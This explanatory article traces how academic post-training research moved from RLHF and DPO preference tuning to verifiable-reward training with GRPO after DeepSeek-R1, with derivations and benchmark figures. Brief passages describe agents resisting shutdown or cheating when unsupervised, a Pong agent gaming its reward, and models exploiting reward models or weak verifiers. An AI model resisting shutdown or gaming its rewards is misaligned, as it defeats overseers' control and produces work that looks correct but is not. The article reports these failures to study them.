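# The academic shift from preference optimization to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after DeepSeek-R1

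## What did academics mean by alignment work before 2025?

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a chunk of one) across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions or solve problems, a stage called post-training. In 2023 and 2024, many university groups worked on a family of post-training methods in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, and they called this work alignment. OpenAI released its model o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Both companies had used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to improve how their models reason through problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the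 answer. Academic attention moved to that technique, which raised the question of what researchers had meant by "alignment" and why they had taken it up.

### From base model to assistant

Researchers call a language model at the end of its first training run a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who helped build several of the open models discussed below, compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 supplies George W. Bush and then runs on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models had learned the fact, but post-training made Tülu 3 usable by a person with a question.

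*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the recipe that became standard for a few years, which OpenAI used to turn the base model GPT-3 into a set of models named InstructGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors wrote examples of good answers and the model was trained to reproduce them, using data that covered about 13,000 prompts.

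Writing good answers is slow and judging them is easier, so the team of about 40 contractors also ranked different answers to the same prompt. Records of these choices are called preference data. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer mentions the Apollo program and a successful lunar landing in 1969, while the other describes people who built a special rocket, walked around and came home safely. Almost anyone can pick the better answer for a child, but few could write a rule that would pick it every time.

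OpenAI used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The number is higher for answers that the contractors would probably prefer. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored InstructGPT's answers to new prompts in place of the contractors, and the training algorithm adjusted InstructGPT to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty kept InstructGPT from drifting far from its supervised starting point, because a reward model gives reliable scores only on text that resembles its own training data. This method of building a reward from human comparisons and training a model with it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

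InstructGPT's alignment training had a large effect on users relative to the computation it required. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's initial training.

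### Two meanings of one word

Alignment in the broad sense means making AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked, "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" The failures they listed included agents that prevent people from switching them off, cheat when nobody is supervising them, or build further agents to help them reach their goals. They wanted methods that would still work on agents with superhuman performance in many fields, and regarded anything less as a stopgap.

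In the narrow sense, alignment means tuning a language model on preferences so that people like its answers better. Researchers can do this without having any view about superhuman agents.

The two senses share a word because RLHF began partly as safety research. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human judgments to train agents that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A network learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained to score well with that network. With 900 comparisons, gathered in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted a method for useful tasks, most of which have no built-in score. It was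 also concerned that an AI system might optimize an objective that differs from what its designers value. A small example occurred in one of the team's own experiments. When it gathered comparisons only at the start of training on Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

Reinforcement learning from human ratings has a long literature, some of it from universities. W. Bradley Knox's work with Peter Stone on agents that learn from human scores goes back to 2008, and Knox wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject at the University of Texas at Austin in 2012. Christiano and colleagues cited this earlier literature and presented their own contribution as scaling up the approach. Universities therefore had their own history of work on preference learning, but the version for language models came from companies,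 along with the vocabulary of alignment.

In a podcast interview about existential risk, Daniel Filan introduced Paul Christiano as someone who had gone to OpenAI to research alignment and had ended up running its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, and Ouyang and colleagues presented instruction following as alignment. They wrote that models that invent facts, write toxic text or are simply unhelpful "are not aligned with their users", and cited the 2018 agenda of Leike and colleagues for the idea of acting on a user's intention. These failures were much more ordinary than a disabled off-switch. In one example, a user asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replies with more writing assignments of the same kind, while InstructGPT starts the story.

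Ouyang and colleagues conceded that work on current models does not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman ones. They argued that using real systems with real customers quickly shows which techniques work, and that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems build on RLHF. They also did not claim to have aligned their model to human values. The model followed the preferences of mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time and worked from instructions written by OpenAI.

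At least some later papers adopted the vocabulary without the cautions. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (February 2023) has a section on aligning language models with instructions. Its example is a model told to give the sentiment of "I like this movie", and the section treats alignment solely as a matter of whether the output follows the instruction.

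In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, but he rejected counting progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. The forum post *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* records his description of RLHF as a "basic solution" meant to let researchers move on to harder alignment problems. One of these was debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

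RLHF became commercially important after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, with a training recipe close to InstructGPT's. People disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one side held that imitating good examples works nearly as well and that RLHF mattered little to revenue. The other side replied that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities research as an investment of some $10 billion. That reply overstates RLHF's role, since InstructGPT also had a supervised stage. But contractors preferred InstructGPT to OpenAI's supervised-only model about 73% of the time, so the supervised stage does not explain everything either. Whatever RLHF's exact contribution, anyone who wanted to build an open rival to ChatGPT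 now had a reason to learn it, even if they had no interest in safety.

### The surge of 2023 and 2024

RLHF was hard to learn. It runs several large networks at once and generates new text throughout training, and small changes in settings can ruin a run. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that in the spring of 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF openly, and that most open models labeled "aligned" had gone through only supervised fine-tuning.

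In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO is an alternative to RLHF that trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. The researchers were all at Stanford University, and one was also at the research institute CZ Biohub. They mentioned safety as one aim of controlling a model's behaviour, but they argued for DPO on engineering grounds. RLHF was complex, often unstable and computationally demanding, and DPO did as well or better in their tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

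People found data and settings that made DPO work well in practice only in about the autumn of 2023. That October, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, published *Zephyr*. They trained the Zephyr model from a base model with 7 billion parameters by the French company Mistral, using no human annotation. Their preference data came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of 64,000 prompts with four answers each, which OpenAI's GPT-4 had rated. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 chips. On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which was ten times as large and trained with RLHF on a large body of human judgments, scored 6.86.

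Tunstall and colleagues called their aim "intent alignment" and said that they meant helpfulness and had not considered safety. Their results table has a column headed "Align" that lists each model's training method, such as supervised fine-tuning, RLHF or DPO. By this usage, a model is aligned once it has been trained with such a method. A month later, in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested their model, Zephyr, for toxic text. It failed on 64% of its outputs, which shows that the label told readers little about harm. The result does not show that DPO was at fault, because DPO lowered the toxicity of Ivison and Wang's own model of the same size from 7% to 0.5%.

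Ivison and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, reused Zephyr's DPO settings and were surprised to find that they worked on a model with 70 billion parameters. Their Tülu 2 model improved most in open-ended conversation. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate rose from 86.6% to 95.1%. DPO made little or no difference on tests of knowledge and programming, and the 70-billion-parameter model's score on a multilingual question-answering test fell from 53.6 to 35.8. Preference tuning of this kind made models more pleasant to talk to, as judged mostly by another model, but not much more capable.

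Lambert credits Zephyr and Tülu 2 with prompting researchers to publish many variants of the DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize. IPO changed the formula to curb overfitting, ODPO accounted for how strongly one answer was preferred to the other, and ORPO and SimPO removed the frozen reference copy of the model that DPO needs. Lambert says the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. By March 2025 there were enough of these papers to warrant a review, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

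Much of the work also depended on companies' models, even for preference data. Zephyr and Tülu 2 both started from company base models, trained on preference ratings from GPT-4 rather than directly from people, and reported scores that GPT-4 had assigned.

### Who counts as academic

"Academic" here means done at universities, as Stanford's DPO paper was. Hugging Face and Ai2 are harder to classify. Hugging Face is a company, and Ai2 is a nonprofit research institute with more computing power than most university groups have. Its largest Tülu 2 model trained for about seven days on a 512-core slice of Google's TPU chips. But both organizations published their models, data and code for others to build on, and a well-equipped university lab could have run the Zephyr recipe. Tülu 2 was also joint work with a university, and Lambert co-wrote both Tülu 2 and Zephyr. Any claim about what "academics"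 did in these years depends somewhat on how such cases are classified, so it is safer to name Ai2 and Hugging Face separately than to count them as academia or industry.

The history so far does not establish why the surge happened. University groups may have taken up preferences because ChatGPT had shown that preferences mattered, in which case one would expect them to follow the leading companies to whatever they did next. They may have cared about alignment in the broad sense and seen RLHF, as Christiano did, as a first step towards it. Or they may have taken up preferences because a public dataset, a short piece of code and an afternoon on 16 chips were enough to produce a publishable result, whatever the companies were doing and whatever one believed about superhuman AI. DeepSeek-R1 makes it possible to test these explanations against each other, at least roughly, because it changed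 what researchers knew about the companies' methods and what they could try for themselves, but did not change the broad problem of alignment.

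## How do preference optimization and verifiable-reward training work?

Preference optimization and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) both make a model more likely to give good answers and less likely to give bad ones. Preference optimization uses comparisons between answers, while RLVR uses a program called a verifier to check each answer, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem. Researchers commonly use DPO for preference optimization and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek-R1 made popular, for RLVR. The core of each algorithm's update is nearly the same, although their formulas look different.

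### From a reward to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the objective of RLHF, a high reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy made after supervised fine-tuning. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, π₀(y) the probability that the reference model gives to it, and r(y) the reward. RLHF looks for the model that maximizes the average of the following quantity over the answers it writes:

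r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The log term uses the natural logarithm, and its average over answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the model could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the fact that this problem has an exact solution:

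π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The best possible model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then divided by Z. Z is the sum of all these products, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is about 2.7 times what it was under the reference model. The formula is hard to use directly because Z is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt.

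Taking logarithms and rearranging turns the formula around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

Any model is therefore the best model for some reward, and anyone can read most of that reward off the model by checking how far it has raised or lowered each answer's probability. Rafailov and colleagues call this the implicit reward. The awkward Z is still there, but comparisons depend only on differences between rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, the probability that people prefer answer w to answer l is

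P(w over l) = σ(r(w) − r(l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z, and it cancels. The cancellation costs nothing, because two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt lead to the same preferences and the same best model.

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the choice the annotator made:

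loss = −log σ( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

Computing the loss requires the probability of each of the two answers under each of the two models. Lambert writes the core of this calculation in four lines of code.

Suppose β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-ratio, log(π/π₀), to 2 for the preferred answer and lowered it to −1 for the rejected one. The model now gives the preferred answer about 7.4 times its original probability and the rejected answer about 0.37 times. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3, the modelled preference about 0.57 and the loss about 0.55. Before training, the model and its reference were identical, so the margin was 0, the preference 0.5 and the loss 0.69. These large changes in probability therefore raised the modelled preference by only about 0.07. To reach 0.9, the two log-ratios would have to differ by about 22 instead of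 3. With β = 1, a difference of about 2.2 would be enough, which is why a large β keeps the model close to its reference.

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step depends on the probability the model still gives to the wrong ordering (0.43 in the example), so pairs the model already separates well have little effect. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

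### From a checked answer to a GRPO update

RLVR replaces the learned reward with an automated check. For a math problem, a program can extract the final answer and compare it with the known one, and for a programming problem, it can run tests. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a looser check in SWE-RL, a project that trained a model to repair software. The reward came from a simple rule that compared the model's code changes with known correct ones.

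Developers need an algorithm to turn the scores from these checks into updates to the model. RLHF usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an extra network, the value model, to predict how much reward to expect, and then reinforces answers that score higher than predicted. The value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, and it is hard to train well because normally only the last token of an answer receives a score. In February 2024, DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* to remove the need for a value model.

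GRPO estimates the expected reward from a group of the model's answers to the same prompt. The current model writes these answers, called rollouts, and each one receives a score, which in RLVR is usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the optimizer raises or lowers the probability of each answer. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

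If two of the eight rollouts in a group are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. If seven of the eight were correct, each correct answer would get +0.38 and the single wrong one −2.65. GRPO therefore gives the rarer outcome an advantage of greater magnitude, whether that outcome is a correct answer to a hard problem or a wrong answer to an easy one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

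GRPO uses clipping to discourage large changes to the model when it is updated several times on one batch of rollouts. Developers may want to reuse a batch because rollouts take a lot of compute to generate, but the batch goes stale as the model changes. For every token, GRPO computes the ratio between its probability now and its probability when the model wrote it. The objective stops improving once this ratio rises above a limit such as 1.2 in a correct answer, or falls below a limit such as 0.8 in a wrong one. DeepSeek made only one update per batch in *DeepSeekMath*, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the same simplification in its analysis. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that with repeated updates, the optimizer's momentum, the part of each step that carries over from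 earlier steps, can push the model past the clipping limits.

DeepSeek's original GRPO kept RLHF's penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which follows a GRPO variant called DAPO, drops the penalty to encourage exploration, rewards only correctness, and uses only groups with at least one correct and one wrong answer. Other variants correct a bias in how the original algorithm treats long answers.

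### The reward and the optimizer are separate choices

DPO does not have to be used with human preferences, nor GRPO with verifiable rewards, although people often pair them this way. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO with a learned reward model, which scored 64 rollouts for each question. DeepSeek remarked that comparing answers within a group suits reward models, because they usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. With this set-up, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. The reward model had learned from checks of correctness, but one trained on people's choices could take its place. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* classifies GRPO as an RLHF method.

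DPO can also learn from a verifier. A developer samples several answers to a mathematics problem from the supervised model, checks them, and pairs a correct answer with a wrong one. Nobody expresses a preference, and the loss stays the same. *DeepSeekMath* lists DPO in this form, with a rule as the source of the reward, and notes that the source would be human preference in general domains.

Preference labels can also come from the gap in quality between two models. Lambert describes a method called Delta Learning, which Ai2 used for its Olmo 3 model. It takes the preferred answer from a strong model and the rejected answer from a weak one, for example from versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters.

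A developer also has to decide when the model should write its training answers. DPO normally uses a fixed set, while GRPO draws new answers from the model as it changes. DeepSeek compared these approaches using rejection sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method that trains only on correct answers. One version used answers from the initial model, and the other used answers from the current model. They performed similarly early in training, but the version with new answers did clearly better later, when the current model differed more from the initial one. The test used a model with 1.3 billion parameters and did not involve DPO, but it suggests that DPO with a verifier would also perform worse if it relied on old answers.

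That difference is also a matter of degree. Liquid AI trained its LFM2 model with DPO on partly fresh data and then finished with RLVR, according to Lambert. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual view that GRPO needs answers from the current model, and derive a version of its logic that allows answers from other sources.

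A research group that switched from DPO on a public preference dataset to GRPO on mathematics problems simultaneously changed the source of its labels, when it sampled responses, and its loss function. Of these changes, only the new source of labels moved its training away from human preferences.

### "Your GRPO is secretly DPO"

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argued in *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* that the two loss functions do essentially the same thing. The team, mostly from universities with some members at Huawei, posted the paper in October 2025 and revised it in January 2026.

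Their derivation starts by splitting a group into correct and wrong answers. All correct answers have the same advantage, and so do all wrong ones. In the group with two correct answers out of eight, correct answers make up a quarter of the group and have an advantage of 1.73, for a total upward push of 0.43. Wrong answers make up three quarters and have an advantage of −0.58, for a total downward push of 0.43. The two always balance. If p is the share of correct answers, each push equals √(p(1 − p)), and the GRPO objective becomes

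√(p(1 − p)) × (average over correct answers − average over wrong answers)

where each average is taken over the clipped probability ratios. Machine-learning researchers call an objective of this form contrastive, because it pulls good examples up against bad ones. DPO does the same with one good and one bad answer.

Two later papers reach similar results. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites GRPO as a sum over all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with binary rewards and no clipping, GRPO and DPO update the model in the same direction for each pair and differ only in the positive weight they give that pair.

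However, DPO and GRPO differ substantially in how they weight each pair. DPO's weight shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. GRPO's depends only on how many answers in the group were correct, and it is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the answers are all correct or all incorrect. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, removing DPO's weight could ruin a model, so two methods that differ only by a positive weight can still produce quite different models. "Secretly DPO" is a fair description of the direction in which GRPO moves a model on a given pair, but it overstates how similar the resulting models are.

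Wu and colleagues also used the derivation to question why GRPO needs groups. They think groups help because they contrast correct answers with wrong ones, whereas the common explanation is that a large group gives an accurate estimate of the expected reward. A correct and a wrong answer to the same prompt come from the same model, so the updates computed from them tend to share a lot of random noise, and subtracting one update from the other removes some of it. If this is right, one correct and one wrong answer should be enough.

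They tested this with groups of two answers. When the two disagree, the correct one gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong one −1, and when they agree both get 0. These values are coarse, but their averages over many pairs are proportional to the advantages from a large group. If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, a correct answer is paired with a wrong one three times out of four, so its advantage averages +0.75, and a wrong answer's averages −0.25. A large group would give +1.73 and −0.58, which are larger by the same factor.

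The main experiment compared groups of two rollouts with groups of 16 on the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each run made ten passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems, and the resulting models were tested on five benchmarks. In the January 2026 version of the paper, groups of two achieved 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16 with 12.5% of the rollouts (150,000 instead of 1.2 million) and 21% of the training time.

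Some losses were larger than the average suggests. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, the distilled model solved 56.4% of problems at least once in 32 attempts after training with groups of 16, but only 46.8% after training with groups of two. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data did better with the smaller groups, rising from 34.2% to 38.9%. The competition has just 30 problems, so neither result is precise. The team also raised the number of prompts from 32 to 256, to keep 512 rollouts in each batch, and made the learning rate eight times higher to compensate for the smaller number of updates. The experiment therefore supports using two rollouts per prompt together with these other changes, rather than the narrower claim that group size does not matter.

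Difficult problems are a weak point for groups of two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends groups of two when the model solves between 30% and 70% of its problems, and larger groups for hard ones. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, two rollouts will contain one success and one failure only 18% of the time, while 16 rollouts will contain at least one of each about 81% of the time. Wu and colleagues answer that eight separate pairs offer about as many chances as one group of 16. This is true, since at least one of the eight pairs will contain both a success and a failure about 80% of the time, but eight pairs also require as many rollouts as one group of 16. The main saving they reported came from giving the smaller groups an eighth of the rollouts, so their answer doesn't show that the saving would hold on hard problems.

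The experiment did not include DPO. A model trained with groups of two still learns from fresh answers that a verifier has checked, so the results don't show whether DPO on a fixed set of verified pairs would do as well. The mathematical analysis also covers only rewards of 0 and 1, and Wu and colleagues leave graded rewards to later work.

### What each method needs

| | DPO on preference pairs | GRPO with a reward model | GRPO with a verifier |
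|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer | Prompts, plus data to train the reward model | Prompts with known answers or tests |
| New answers during training | None | A group for each prompt | A group for each prompt |
| Large models in use | Trained model and reference model | Trained model, reward model and usually a reference model | Trained model, and sometimes a reference model |
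| Tasks | Any task where someone can compare answers | Any task where someone can compare answers | Tasks with an automatic check |

DPO can run on less memory than the table suggests. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its probabilities once, store them and unload the model, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half. GRPO uses less memory than PPO because it has no value model, and using a verifier saves further memory because it is usually a small program rather than a neural network.

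Sampling takes up about 60% of GRPO's training time, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. At DeepSeek's setting of 64 rollouts per question, one full pass through the 144,000 questions in *DeepSeekMath* would require about 9.2 million answers. Sampling also takes longer when the answers are longer. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with groups of 16 answers in 8.5 hours on four GPUs. A distilled reasoning model of the same size, whose answers could be twice as long, took 38.4 hours on the same problems.

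GRPO also needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. If the model never solves a problem, no group contains a correct answer, so there is nothing to reinforce. DPO does not need this, because a stronger model or a person can write the preferred answer.

The restriction to checkable problems comes from the verifier, not from GRPO. A program can mark an equation or run code, but there is no answer key for explaining the moon landing to a six-year-old. Training on that request requires a judgment of quality, whatever the algorithm.

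### How each method fails

DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 and −4 give the same loss of 0.55 as the +2 and −1 in the worked example. At −1 and −4, the model has cut the preferred answer to 0.37 times its original probability and the rejected answer to about 0.02 times. The lost probability goes to answers that are not in the dataset and that nobody has judged. Lambert shows signs of this in a run with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the gap widened as intended but the preferred answers' probability could still drift down.

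A poor reference model causes a related problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show that the equivalence of DPO and RLHF depends on an assumption that can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer. In their worked example, the reference model gives the rejected answer 148 times the probability of the preferred one. Training lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.55, as it should, but the rejected answer is still about seven times as likely as the preferred one.

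The typical failure with a learned reward model is over-optimization, in which the model being trained produces answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not like. More training makes this worse. The penalty for drifting from the starting model exists largely to limit this problem.

A verifier avoids the errors of a learned judge, but it rewards only what it checks. If it checks only the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as correct reasoning, and GRPO reinforces every token leading to the guess. Buggy code also gets rewarded when the tests miss the bug. *DeepSeekMath* points out that all these algorithms rely completely on the reward signal, and that about 20% of the labels are wrong even in PRM800K, a set of mathematical reasoning steps that trained annotators carefully labelled.

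With GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, as the worked example showed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* traces this to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which sets the size of the whole update when rewards are binary. As the model improves, it solves more of its training problems on every attempt, so a growing share of its rollouts contributes nothing to training. DAPO discards groups with uniform rewards and samples again, which keeps the batches useful but requires more sampling and doesn't help with problems the model never solves.

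## What happened between September 2024 and mid-2025?

In March 2022, a Stanford group published a method for training language models on their own correct answers. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent demonstration of how much reinforcement learning could improve reasoning, but OpenAI did not explain how to reproduce it. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with a description of the method and weights that anyone could download.

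### The parts available before o1

In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues wanted a model to write out its reasoning before it answered, but few datasets contain such reasoning. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and about ten worked examples. GPT-J attempted every question in a training set in the style of those examples. The team fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the right answer and discarded the rest. The improved model then wrote the next round of training data, and the team repeated the loop until scores stopped rising.

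On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trained model scored 72.5%. GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly scored 60.0%, and a fine-tuned model 30 times as large scored 73.0%. The model learned nothing from questions it never answered correctly, much as GRPO learns nothing from a group of wrong answers. For these questions, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and then trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed.

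The STaR paper also showed that its method approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the usual reward in RLVR. Unlike GRPO, which makes wrong answers less likely, STaR only discarded them. Its tasks were also fairly easy: arithmetic, commonsense questions and grade-school math.

*RL-STaR* (2024), a theoretical analysis of STaR, lists seven extensions of the method from 2024 and 2025. One of these, V-STaR, used DPO to train a verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, so some researchers were already combining preference optimization with checked answers.

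*DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, came from the company DeepSeek, but three of its lead authors were interns there with affiliations at Tsinghua or Peking University. The paper contained most of the elements of DeepSeek's later method, but it used rule-checked answers and GRPO in separate experiments. The GRPO experiment also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which left little room for the model to check its work or try a second approach.

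After GRPO training, the model's most common answer across many attempts was correct more often, but the number of problems it solved at least once did not rise. *DeepSeekMath* concludes that training had probably made correct answers more reliable without improving the model's fundamental capabilities. Several DeepSeekMath researchers, including Junxiao Song, who had proposed GRPO, later helped build R1.

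### o1 and Tülu 3

OpenAI's o1 was a reasoning model, meaning it wrote a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. It did much better than earlier models on competition mathematics and programming. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning but did not publish the algorithm, the data or the rewards, and users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. Six months after o1's release, *DAPO* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, still complained that OpenAI had concealed the key technical details. University researchers could see that a leading company had found something important, but they could not study o1's full reasoning or train another model on it.

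In November 2024, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) at Ai2 and the University of Washington named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO and finally RLVR. The RLVR prompts came from school and competition mathematics and from instructions that a program can check. The team released the data, code and model from each stage.

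RLVR was a finishing step in this recipe. The team later added results for a model with 405 billion parameters, whose average score across ten tests rose from 77.5 after supervised fine-tuning to 79.6 after DPO and 80.7 after RLVR. DPO therefore added about twice as much to the average as RLVR. On the MATH benchmark, however, DPO lowered the score from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR raised it to 67.3. RLVR's gains were useful, but they gave little indication that it could be the main stage of training.

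Ai2 and its university partners published their work on RLVR two months before R1, so it was not a response to R1. It is less clear whether they worked independently of the leading companies. Lambert and colleagues called RLVR novel, but they described the whole recipe as a mixture of new techniques, academic research and partial details of proprietary methods, and OpenAI's o1 had been public for two months by then.

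### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes two models. As an experiment, DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human examples would restrict how the model learned to reason. It used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each inside its own tags.

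For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. Each answer earned one reward for being correct and another, with equal weight, for using the tags properly. GRPO then used these rewards to update the model. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had found that models exploit them during long training runs.

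R1-Zero's training run lasted 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million in total. In the expanded version of the paper, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers grew longer throughout training. Both length and accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, 64 times the limit in *DeepSeekMath*.

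During training, R1-Zero suddenly began to write "wait" more often as it re-examined its work. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and argued that the model had developed strategies nobody had taught it. However, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many examples of reasoning. Some web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may therefore have led R1-Zero to make more frequent use of a habit it had already learned from text.

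R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek built the second model, R1, by returning to the base model and adding more training stages. The table gives scores on AIME, on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | IFEval | GPQA Diamond |
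|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning from the base model | 77.9 | 46.6 | 75.8 |
| R1, stage 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 66.1 |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards | 74.0 | 72.0 | 70.7 |
| R1, stage 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 71.2 |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 83.3 | 71.5 |

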